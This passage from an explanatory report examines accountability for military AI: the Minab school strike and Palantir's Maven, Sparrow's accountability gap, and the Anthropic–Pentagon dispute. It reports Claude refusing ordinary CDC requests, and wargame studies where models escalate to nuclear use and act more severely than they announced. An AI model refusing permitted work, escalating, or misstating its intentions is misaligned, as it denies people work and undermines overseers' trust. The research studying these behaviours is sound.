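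The United States has applied different standards when judging commanders for their troops' crimes. In 1945 a US military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death because he had failed to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. In 1971 a US court-martial tried Captain Ernest Medina over his company's massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. The judge told the jury that it could convict Medina only if he had actually known about the killings, and the jury acquitted him.

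When commanders use software, there is also the question of what they should know about it. Cooper needed to know whether Maven checked the age of a target record, because some of his staff reportedly expected a warning if anything was wrong. He did not need to understand its code. A short test before the war, like the one Poland could now run on its former barracks, could have shown whether Maven made this check.

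Bo says such systems include functions that flag the age of data and prompt users to verify it again. If Maven had this function and Central Command did not set it up properly, that failure would itself breach the duty to take precautions. If Maven had none, the staff relied on a safeguard that did not exist, which would also reflect badly on the command.

Commanders will find it harder to plead ignorance next time, because since September any officer who uses Maven has had reason to know that staff can mistake the lack of a warning for proof that a record is sound.

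### Why Palantir would be hard to sue

If the families in Minab sued Palantir in an American court, arguing that Maven was defective because it did not warn users about old records, they would first have to prove that the lack of a warning caused the strike. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides.

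Palantir could then rely on the government contractor defence. The Supreme Court established it in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch of a crashed helicopter. The defence protects a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of.

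These conditions suit a helicopter hatch better than software that changes every few weeks. If the Pentagon asked only for a system that "supports target development", it approved no precise specification about old records. The duty to warn could also be a problem for Palantir. Some of its employees maintain the software at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. If they knew that officers expected warnings that Maven could not give, the company should have told the Pentagon, but no public evidence shows that they knew.

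Even if this defence failed, a court would probably dismiss the case because the strike took place in combat. The federal law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims arising from the armed forces' combatant activities in time of war, and courts have extended that protection to contractors. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, relatives of the dead sued the government and companies that had built the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims, although Congress had not declared war. It reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the armed forces fire on in combat, including those they fire on by mistake.

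The protection is weaker when a contractor has ignored the military's instructions, but nothing suggests that Palantir did. The Pentagon is in a better position than the families, because it could claim under the contract if Maven did not do what Palantir had promised, and it can refuse to buy more. But it has little incentive to sue over a mistake that it has not publicly admitted. American law largely lets a military supplier avoid responsibility by pointing to its customer's role, which the SCHUFA judgment prevented a credit agency from doing.

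### Sparrow's argument for an accountability gap

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that some weapons would leave nobody to blame. He imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. It has not malfunctioned, and no human told it to kill prisoners. His argument can be set out in six steps:

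1. It is wrong to fight a war by means that leave nobody who can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. If a highly autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the candidates are its designers, the officer who sent it and the weapon itself.
3. The designers cannot fairly answer for it if they warned the buyer about the risk, or if the weapon learned to act in ways they could not predict.
4. The officer cannot fairly answer for it, because the officer did not control the weapon's choice.
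5. The weapon cannot answer for it, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people in a way that leaves nobody answerable treats their lives as worth very little. This is attractive, but he may be asking too much. Soldiers also die because a gun barrel bursts or the wind carries a shell off course, and few people think an army may use artillery only if it can find someone to blame for every such death.

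Sparrow's argument depends mostly on the fourth step. He accepts that officers answer for ordinary weapons that go astray, because they knew the risk when they fired. But he thinks holding them responsible becomes unfair as a weapon makes more of its own choices. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough to weaken an officer's control but are not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

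Maven is very different from Sparrow's aircraft. It recommended the school as a target for the first day, but people approved the target and launched the missiles. Sparrow's argument applies to Minab only if their approval was such a formality that the software had in effect decided. The press accounts point to another problem, that several people each had a small part in the decision and relied on the others.

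### Replies to Sparrow

The military lawyer Michael Schmitt argued in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that somebody always chooses to deploy the weapon. An officer who deploys a weapon knowing that it cannot recognise a surrender has behaved recklessly, even if the officer does not pick the victims.

This works well for weapons that often make mistakes, but less well for those that rarely do. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly attacks civilians once in every 1,000 attacks, while soldiers in the same conditions do so five times. An officer who chooses the weapon has acted responsibly, yet 10,000 attacks will still include about ten wrongful ones, and the officer may not deserve blame for any of them. Sparrow would call this a gap. One could also call it an accident rate, and prefer it to the 50 wrongful attacks soldiers would have carried out.

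In "Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare" (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. They compare this to signing a blank cheque. The person would answer for the deaths because they had promised to, even if they hadn't caused them. A general who faced disgrace over one wrongful attack would probably ask harder questions before signing. The market access rule similarly gives a brokerage's chief executive a reason to ask about its trading controls.

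The general could lose a command or a pension over the promise, but it could not justify prison, because criminal courts punish people for their own guilt, which nobody can take on by signing a form. A government could also choose a junior officer to sign. Still, a narrower promise might have helped at Minab. If the commander had been required to certify that staff had compared each target with a recent image, somebody would have had to check whether they had.

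Crootof, who later blamed the Pentagon's targeting process for preventable mistakes, proposed a different remedy in "War Torts" (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. She argued that autonomous weapons could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody could be convicted of a crime. She therefore wanted states to pay for these weapons' serious violations of the law of war, even if nobody was at fault. She compared this to the growth of tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many people.

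Having to pay without proof of fault would also give a state more incentive to check its targets. At the Vincennes rate of about $250,000 per person, compensation for the 156 deaths on the Minab prosecutor's list would be $39 million. That is $39,000 for each of the first day's 1,000 targets, far more than it costs to have an analyst spend half an hour studying a new satellite image.

Crootof's 2016 proposal would not have covered the school, because a person approved the target. In a 2022 article, also called "War Torts", she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, even in lawful attacks. The main practical objection is that states would have to agree to pay, and the ones that carry out the most strikes would pay the most. The US already makes voluntary payments to some victims, but without admitting wrongdoing or aiming to cover the full loss. A rich state might also come to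 treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians, which is a reason to keep criminal trials for reckless officers.

### A gap in the law or a failure to apply it?

For the state, Minab mainly shows a failure to apply the law. The duty to verify targets already exists, the US accepts it, and the evidence of a breach is strong. War torts would spare the families from proving the breach, but the families would still need a court that could make the US pay. The law does have a gap for the supplier, which judges created deliberately because they did not want lawsuits to influence how the armed forces fight.

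Whether any individual is liable depends on facts that the Pentagon has not released. If an officer went ahead knowing that the images were seven years old, that was at least dereliction under existing law, and possibly a war crime. If the analyst recorded the change, the planners never saw the note, and each reviewer reasonably trusted the one before, it may be that nobody is guilty of anything serious. That would be a different accountability gap from Sparrow's, because it would come from dividing a decision among many people. The software would matter mainly because it gave them one more thing to trust.

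Rona warns that spreading responsibility this way is dangerous because people who do not expect to answer for a mistake have less reason to prevent it. A ban on autonomous weapons would not help, since a person approved every step at Minab. An armed force could do more by requiring one named officer per target to confirm the date of the latest image and search the other databases for notes about the site. If the officer skipped those checks, a court-martial would know whose duty they were.

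## Language models as decision-makers in simulated nuclear crises

Maven recommended targets for a war that people had already decided to fight. Language models could also advise on larger decisions, such as whether to threaten a nuclear strike. Researchers study this in wargames where models play national leaders in a crisis.

### How a simulated crisis works

A language model takes part in a wargame by exchanging text with a program. Before each turn, the program sends the model a description of its country, the history of the crisis and a list of permitted actions. The model writes out some reasoning and chooses from the list. The program works out the consequences and includes them in the next message, since the model has no record of the game apart from these messages.

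In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early simulation in which the same model played eight invented countries. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. A separate model summarised the consequences, and the researchers did not tell the players they were in a simulation.

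Each action earned points for its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A country that de-escalated once, postured once and launched one nuclear strike on the same day would score 62. One nuclear strike cancels out thirty acts of de-escalation, so rare events can dominate the average.

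The researchers ran ten games per model in each of three scenarios: a neutral one, one that began after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. No model's average score fell significantly over the two weeks, and GPT-3.5's rose from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in one or two of every thousand actions. GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

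These games had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three versions of ChatGPT. An American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players advise the president on how to respond and when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move the weapon misfires, causing Chinese casualties, and the players then plan for China's reaction. This game had no nuclear options.

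GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon handle targeting. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

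The researchers also had each model write out a discussion among six team members. These imaginary advisers hardly disagreed, and describing them as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the outcome. Such a model would have been of little use to a staff that wanted to rehearse a debate.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The two sides were nuclear powers loosely based on the US and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army.

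Both sides chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, which ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It could see what the opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, and a separate record of serious deceptions faded more slowly.

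Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more forceful action, and a lead of five points won the game.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Times it reached "tactical use" or higher | Times it reached "strategic threat" or higher |
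|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The wins exclude the games that models played against themselves. The last two columns include them and count both sides.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It usually avoided escalation and lost to the other models in games without a deadline, but it reached the range Payne calls tactical nuclear use in every game that had one. In a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn, reasoned that it had no turns left to recover, and won with a limited nuclear strike. In another game, it chose several strikes on military targets, which the accident rule turned into an all-out attack on cities.

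All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Two cases were accidents that followed severe choices by GPT-5.2, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

Threats rarely made an opponent back down. After any action at the nuclear level, including a warning, the other side de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. After actions in the tactical range or above, the figure was 18 per cent according to the paper's main text and 14 per cent according to an appendix. Announcements predicted behaviour poorly. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels most of its actions were more severe than it had announced.

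No model surrendered or made even a symbolic concession, although eight of the 30 options allowed it. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

### Use or signalling in 95 per cent of games?

The study's best-known figure, 95%, has caused confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* applies it to the use of nuclear weapons. The paper gives the same percentage for both. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and in 20 of the 21, at least one side reached the range labelled tactical use. The exception to the second count must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither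 side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

Axios therefore reports the paper's finding accurately, but the figure may slightly overstate nuclear use because the range also includes two options in which a side threatens enemy cities without firing anything. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if these occurred in three different games and no nuclear weapon was used later in any of them, nuclear weapons would still have been used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent.

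### Did the rules reward escalation?

The scoring gave the models good reason to escalate. The more forceful side gained territory, territory decided the winner, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. Conceding meant losing territory, and no settlement could benefit both sides. The scenarios added to the pressure. In one, the models read that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence of what a model would advise a government that could negotiate.

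The effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, because Payne built them into particular scenarios. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the player's country or government faced destruction, which might explain some of GPT-5.2's escalation. The contest for minerals is better evidence of a deadline effect, because GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons even though losing meant economic decline rather than destruction.

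A model's training evidently matters in addition to the rules, though 21 games are too few to measure how much. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond signalling.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, argues that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay supplied a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, then ran detailed scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when a side was about to lose the conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. More realism seems to have made all-out war less common without eliminating nuclear strikes, but the article gives no rates to compare with Payne's.

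### Asking the same question five times

A single game cannot show whether a model would make the same choice again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with 151 short scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Experts in international relations wrote the scenarios so that different real countries could take the same role. Using every combination of countries and added sentences produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

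In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state to choose one of five options: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

| Model | Advised a nuclear threat | Advised nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer all five times | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
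| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

GPT-5.2 almost never advised nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study, yet it reached the tactical range in all of Payne's games with deadlines. Part of this difference arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. If each side launched a nuclear strike on a random 2 per cent of its turns, nearly half of all games lasting 16 turns would include at least one strike. The rest is probably because the model answered single questions as an adviser in one study and fought a long contest to win in the other.

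Consistency is no guarantee of restraint. Gemini gave the steadiest answers and also advised nuclear use most often.

The models' advice depended heavily on the country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and just under 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may be partly appropriate, since nuclear doctrines differ, and some answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences to the prompt had smaller effects. Describing the situation as a threat to the state's survival and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

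A model that is cautious in a crisis can be less cooperative on arms control. Claude advised against cooperation in 54 per cent of its arms control answers, and GLM in 72 per cent. Almost every answer from every model opposed building new nuclear weapons.

The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options leave out much of diplomacy. In a small sample where models could reject all the options, they did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. Four of the seven authors work at Scale AI, which, according to Rivera and colleagues, was developing military decision systems for the US government by 2023. The company has an interest in how buyers test such systems, but the team released its prompts and answers so that others can check the results.

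### Changing the words or the language

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) tested five models with questions they could answer in free text. Their recommendations varied far more than differences in phrasing could explain. They varied less when the model had to respond to a specific incident, probably because that left fewer reasonable choices.

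In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) varied the language of the prompt in a simulated crisis game. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, and a launch guarantees victory. The first nine rounds are fixed, so the model makes only the last decision. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. Each of nine models played every version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

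Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones when its side was already winning comfortably. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. Two other Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese in some scenarios. The remaining five models launched in most runs in every language.

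Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent concludes that the language of reasoning matters more than the language of the question. But the model had launched in only 40 per cent of runs when given the English prompt without any instruction, so telling it to reason in Japanese made little difference, while telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

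Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. This is plausible, since Claude's Japanese answers often mentioned moral consequences or millions of lives, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the model's training data.

Asking for explicit reasoning can also improve a model's decisions. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on battlefield decisions drawn from 136 real conflicts and found that explicit reasoning reduced violations of the law of war. The effect of such an instruction may depend on the kind of decision.

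The person who writes the prompt therefore influences the advice, perhaps without knowing it. After a disastrous decision, an investigator would need the prompt's exact wording, the model version and a record of every attempt, including answers the staff discarded.

### Advice without authority to launch

No state is known to let a language model launch weapons, and Payne does not suggest that any will. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios. He is concerned that models already help human strategists and shape their discussions. In a shorter essay, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) expects that armed forces will soon use AI in less drastic combat decisions as well.

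A model's advice can matter even when a president is free to ignore it, because staff choose which of its options to pass on. An officer who already favours a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model suggests one. If it does so one time in five, the officer has a 67 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once in five attempts.

None of these experiments tested whether a real leader would follow the advice. The people who took a machine's advice in the earlier experiment with aircraft pictures were ordinary adults with little other information. A president can consult intelligence agencies, generals and allies, so a model's influence might be small, though it would be greater if those advisers had all consulted the same model.

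Another objection is that the tested models soon become obsolete. In studies published in the same year, Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, Jensen and colleagues tested 4.5, and Touchent tested 4.6. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to the next model. The sensitivity to wording has lasted longer, appearing in both the 2024 and 2026 studies. A government would have to repeat the tests on each new version, using its own prompts and documents.

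### Rules on nuclear launch

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. He was right; the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

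Petrov had no authority to launch a missile, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. His job was to assess a machine's warning and advise the people above him. A pledge that covers only the launch decision would still allow AI to do that job.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system, though "automatic" could mean that officers have standing orders to launch, rather than that a machine does it.

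Presidents Biden and Xi reached their agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024. It was a political commitment that did not provide for inspections or define human control. It matters mainly because it commits two rivals to the same principle, which makes it harder for either to justify automation by pointing to the other. The two governments discussed human control over military AI again in their 2026 talks.

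In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have prohibited spending on systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It did not pass, but the defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The act sets no penalty for breaching this policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. A later administration can change the review's policy, and an analyst who only forwards a model's summary might count as the human in the loop.

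In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and called for human control over those systems. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

None of these texts requires staff to tell a president that a recommendation came from a language model. A rule could require staff to disclose this, ask the model the same question several times in different words, and report the full range of answers. With GLM-4.7, merely repeating the question would have produced both nuclear and non-nuclear advice on about a third of the benchmark's escalation prompts.

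## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use

Governments can set rules for their own use of language models, as several have for nuclear launch, and suppliers can try to set limits in their contracts. Anthropic did not want the US military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits in February 2026, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Two courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

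### From a $200 million contract to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

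In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract under which the department buys AI services.

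Anthropic gave different reasons for each refusal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

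The mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, an episode recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

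Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

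Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The attack on Iran began the following day, when Claude was still part of the Maven system.

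On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Contract terms, training and updates

A supplier can restrict an AI model in several ways, which differ in how much control the supplier keeps after delivery. The evidence in the California case, most of it from Anthropic but not disputed by the government, gives this picture of the version on Pentagon systems:

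| Method | How it limits the user | What Anthropic could do on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model for certain tasks | Object to a breach, but not see users' requests or block them |
| Training | The model learns to refuse certain requests | Shape each version before delivery, after which the Pentagon and cloud companies test it |
| Live monitoring | Separate software detects harmful use and may block it | Nothing, because the software only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see |
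| Updates | A new version replaces the old one | Offer a new version, which the Pentagon can decline to install |
| Remote control | The supplier changes or disables the model during use | Nothing, because Anthropic has no access after delivery |

The Pentagon at first emphasised the risk that Anthropic could remotely disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Michael gave this warning in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, which supplied the whole rationale for the designation. The government produced no evidence that this was possible. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration to the court on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly train limits into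 a future version. Anthropic called this "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification" in a filing quoted in Law &amp; Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

The revised fear could at least technically come true. As with weapons that learn to recognise targets, even a long series of tests can miss a rare fault. Any number of tests could miss a refusal that occurs only in a situation the testers never imagined.

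The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, so its case depended on whether it trusted the company. The two sides had been negotiating over the contract terms, but those terms could not block any request.

### "An adversary" or "any person"

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. One was made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which sends disputes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The company challenged the other, made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in California, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

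Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She held that Congress was targeting covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth was supposed to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none. The government did not defend his order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it.

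On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (No. 26-1049). That designation rests on section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it.

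Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a person can manipulate a product without any bad motive. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". The majority said this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It concluded that the law applied because Anthropic trains Claude and could train it to refuse certain tasks.

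| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had a chance to respond | Before the ban | Afterwards was enough, because the matter was urgent |
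| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Left the designation in force |

Both courts could be right about what the statutes mean. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, and Congress presumably intended a difference when it wrote "any person" in 2018 instead of "an adversary".

The majority's evidence of an actual risk is less convincing. It relied partly on a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that training can make a model refuse useful work, but reveals little about the version built for the military. However, the majority did not need much evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department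 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her later dissent, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. By the same reasoning, a rule against stealing, maliciously damaging or otherwise interfering with library books would not apply to a librarian who limits loans to two weeks.

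She also warned that the next supplier would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Her reading is more persuasive. Every software supplier arranges and controls what its product does, so under the majority's definition they all manipulate their products. That leaves the secretary's judgement about which suppliers are dangerous as the main limit, and judges will rarely overrule it.

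*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether the ruling would also cover a logistics company that refuses to send its employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills. The logistics example seems far-fetched because the law deals with information technology. The cloud provider is a more realistic worry because it would openly be threatening to deny the government a service.

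### Retaliation or a failed negotiation?

The two courts disagree more sharply about why the Pentagon acted. Both agree that Anthropic's public statements on AI safety were protected speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from punishing people for their opinions.

Lin found that the designation was retaliation for those statements. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and raised no security concern. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". His friendly email the day after the designation also suggests that he did not regard the company as a saboteur.

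The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. Amodei had argued for AI regulation for years without losing any contracts, and the exclusion came only after the company rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

The disagreement arises partly because Lin was also judging the wider bans. A customer worried that a model might fail in combat doesn't need to stop the federal housing finance agency from using it. The designation before the D.C. Circuit was narrower and easier to explain as a purchasing decision. But Michael's memorandum was the main justification for both designations, and Lin found that the one before her was retaliatory. Anthropic's refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, while anger at the company's publicity better explains why the Pentagon tried to cut it off from so many customers.

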